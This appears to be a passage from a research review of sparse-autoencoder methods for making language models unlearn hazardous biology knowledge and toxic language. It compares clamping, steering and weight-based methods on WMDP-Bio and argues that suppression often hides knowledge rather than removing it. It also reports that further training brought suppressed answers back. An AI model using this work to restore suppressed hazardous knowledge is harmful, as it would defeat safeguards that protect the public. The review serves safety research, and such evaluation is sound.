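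The model's wrong answer doesn't look much like ignorance either, since a model that had lost the knowledge should have been unsure. Across all 24 orderings of this question's answer choices, it got five right, about what guessing would give. For other features and questions, the intervention made the answer wrong in anywhere from 2 to 24 orderings. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from replacing it with something false, and say it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

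They needed several features at once to suppress more of the benchmark. They measured how often each feature was active on bioweapons-related text and on Wikipedia articles, discarded those common in the articles, and kept the ones most often active on the bioweapons text. This procedure finds features that are rare in Wikipedia articles, so it could easily select features for ordinary virology.

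They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an established method that fine-tunes a model's weights. RMU makes the model's activations on hazardous text point in a random direction and tries to keep its activations on ordinary text the same. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 50 features lowered WMDP-Bio scores about as much as RMU did. Clamping caused more mistakes than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but seemed to raise the model's prediction error on web text less.

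In a control experiment, the researchers used the biology features to decide where to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. This was much less effective in Gemma 2 2B, so the biology directions mattered there. In Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that almost any large push at the right moment would have disrupted the model enough to lower its score. RMU also seems to have disrupted Gemma 2B, because the model afterwards chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%.

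### Clamping only when the topic comes up

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues introduced a method called Clamp Prime, which slightly raises the activation a feature must reach before the clamp acts, so that the clamp acts less often on text where it isn't needed. They also chose features by comparing hazardous biology text with harmless biology text instead of Wikipedia, which should exclude more ordinary biology features.

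In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, Clamp Prime lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.6% to 29.9%. On harmless questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. A second method, Refusal Clamp, lowered the two scores to 27.2% and 53.5%, and with RMU they were 31.5% and 58.3%. The researchers combined each pair into one score by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy kept on harmless questions by the share lost on hazardous ones. Clamp Prime scored 0.80, RMU 0.81 and Refusal Clamp 0.82, so the three are nearly tied.

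Refusal Clamp lowered the hazardous score the most, but it used the biology features only as a trigger. When one was active, the method changed a different feature, whose label concerned refusal. Subtracting biology features therefore can't explain the lower score. Disruption is a better explanation, especially since the models treated with Refusal Clamp and RMU both produced gibberish when the researchers tried to force them to give the hazardous answers. Khoriaty and colleagues say this attempt was too weak to establish how robust either method is.

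Muhamed and colleagues make the decision for the whole input instead of for each token. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active selected feature}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, the method clamps all the selected features to a negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of Wikipedia passages would exceed it. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, an 80-token question with active features on 30 tokens would have a $\rho(x)$ of 0.375 and trigger the clamp, while a history question with two such tokens would not.

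They tested this on the 522 questions that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly in every order. With the new method, the model got 29.6% of them right, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. For each method, they reported the setting that lowered this score most while keeping at least 99% accuracy on harmless questions the model had known. In a separate comparison, clamping without the whole-input check also lowered accuracy on hazardous questions but caused more errors on harmless ones.

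The harmless questions covered history, computer science, geography and human aging. The researchers included biology among the harmless subjects when they suppressed cybersecurity knowledge, but not when they suppressed hazardous biology, where it would have been most informative. Another of their experiments suggests that suppressing hazardous biology could greatly impair the model's answers to ordinary biology questions. They chose 20 features just by searching the labels for "Biology", and suppressing these also worked better than RMU. A student's question about cell division might well activate those features.

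Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a classifier on SAE features to detect when the model is getting into a forbidden topic, then replace its answer with "I don't know". On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions more than several weight-based methods did, and general accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The method leaves the model's knowledge intact by design, so a low WMDP score can't establish that a model has lost the knowledge.

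### Changing the weights, and a larger model

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) wanted a change that would last after a developer released a model's weights. Their method finds features that are much more active on virology papers than on general biology papers, then fine-tunes the model to make those features less active on the virology papers while keeping the model's activity on general biology close to the original. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured harmless knowledge with high school and college biology questions.

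| Study | Model and method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Harmless subjects tested | Harmless accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Clamp Prime | 58.6% → 29.9% | History, geography, computing, aging | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 58.6% → 31.5% | History, geography, computing, aging | 57.1% → 58.3% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 55.3% → 29.7% | Biology | 55.3% → 54.5% |
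| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 55.3% → 27.8% | Biology | 55.3% → 48.8% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 68.3% → 30.9% | Biology | 76.8% → 74.1% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 68.3% → 34.5% | Biology | 76.8% → 67.8% |

RMU seems to have no side effects when the harmless questions are about history and geography, but it lowers scores by 6 to 9 points when they are about biology. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference, but may not explain all of it, because the two studies used different settings for RMU. The clamping methods might also look worse if researchers tested them on ordinary biology.

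Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same pattern by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU raised perplexity roughly 10,000-fold on hazardous text and 100-fold on harmless but related text, and left it unchanged on unrelated Wikipedia text. RMU seems to have disrupted the whole subject area. Across 12 methods, those with similar forgetting scores could change the inside of a model in very different ways. They studied methods that change the weights and did not test any SAE method.

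CRISP did less damage to related knowledge, but it also made the models write less fluently about biology. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), Llama's average fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU. Gemma's fell from 1.07 to 0.92 with CRISP. Part of the drop in WMDP-Bio score could therefore reflect disruption with CRISP too, though the biology scores suggest the disruption was fairly mild.

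Lasting changes to the weights still don't prove that the knowledge is gone. CRISP trains the model to suppress certain features, but the model could represent the same facts through other features or in activity that the SAE misses. Ashuach and colleagues accept that some information may remain and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also uses SAE features to guide weight changes, moving the model's activity on the unwanted topic into an "irrelevant" region. This too might hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

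Evidence from recovery attempts mostly suggests that suppression hides harmful knowledge rather than removing it. In experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, the suppressed answers gradually returned after further training. Ataee and Triantafillou cite several other studies that recovered knowledge that earlier unlearning methods seemed to have removed.

### A French feature in Gemma 3

The clearest evidence that suppressing a feature can block output without removing knowledge comes from a study of language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 paper, suppressed a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 and tested whether the model could still write, understand and translate French. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were intact. The paper concludes that interventions on SAE features bias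 a model's output without changing its knowledge.

This is good evidence against disruption, because a model that could no longer process French properly shouldn't still understand it. It is also evidence against removal. If the researchers had tested only whether the model wrote French, they might have concluded that it had lost the language.

The study didn't test weapons knowledge, and there are reasons to doubt that the result carries over directly. Every reply has to be in some language, and a single feature may control which one. Consistent with this, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found that changing one feature made Gemma models switch to another language with up to 90% success. Knowledge about pathogens consists of many separate facts, and one feature seems unlikely to control whether a model outputs them. In the WMDP-Bio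 experiments, researchers usually had to suppress several features.

The interventions also affected different abilities. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from a list, which is closer to understanding text than to writing it. In Gemma 2 2B, clamping lowered accuracy on this test, often to near chance, so it affected more than whether the model would write about the topic. But the clamps were strong and the models showed signs of disruption, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

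A closer parallel would be to suppress biology features and then check whether the model could still use the same facts in a task that didn't require stating them, such as spotting a false statement in a passage or translating the passage accurately. If it succeeded, the intervention would have blocked only some ways of expressing the knowledge. The French result makes this outcome more plausible for weapons knowledge, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen.

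### Suppressing abusive language

With abusive language, hiding the output may be what developers want. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) suppressed features for profanity, vulgarity and insults in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and in Gemma 2 2B. The models then continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of each continuation.

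Setting the features to zero lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering, which subtracts a feature's direction at every token, worked much better. It reduced toxicity to nearly zero in GPT-2 and to 0.11 in Gemma at the highest strengths. Strong steering outperformed the other methods tested, including fine-tuning and prompting, by up to 20%.

GPT-2's near-zero score overstates the success of steering, because almost everything it wrote at those strengths was incoherent, and a toxicity detector will usually give nonsense a low score. Steering only when a toxic feature was active preserved much more of GPT-2's fluency but reduced toxicity less. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in nearly every setting. The researchers suggest that Gemma's larger size may help it tolerate steering, or that the difference may come from the two models'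 SAEs, which use different activation rules.

Neither model's scores fell much on seven standard benchmarks. The largest drops at full strength were about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma. But GPT-2 scored nearly as well as before while writing incoherently, so stable benchmark scores are poor evidence that an intervention hasn't disrupted a model.

Feature splitting weakened the intervention. Steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average with a Gemma dictionary of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000. Combining the directions of all the identified toxic features reduced the gap to 0.01.

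Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B retained its knowledge of toxic language under steering. They asked it about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. Its explanations were much the same as without steering, but some of the offensive words were censored or altered. The researchers consider this ideal, since a model without knowledge of what slurs mean couldn't explain why they hurt people. They judged the answers by reading them and did not measure how much knowledge the model retained. If steering had the same effect on answers about bioweapons, the model would keep the knowledge that developers wanted to remove.
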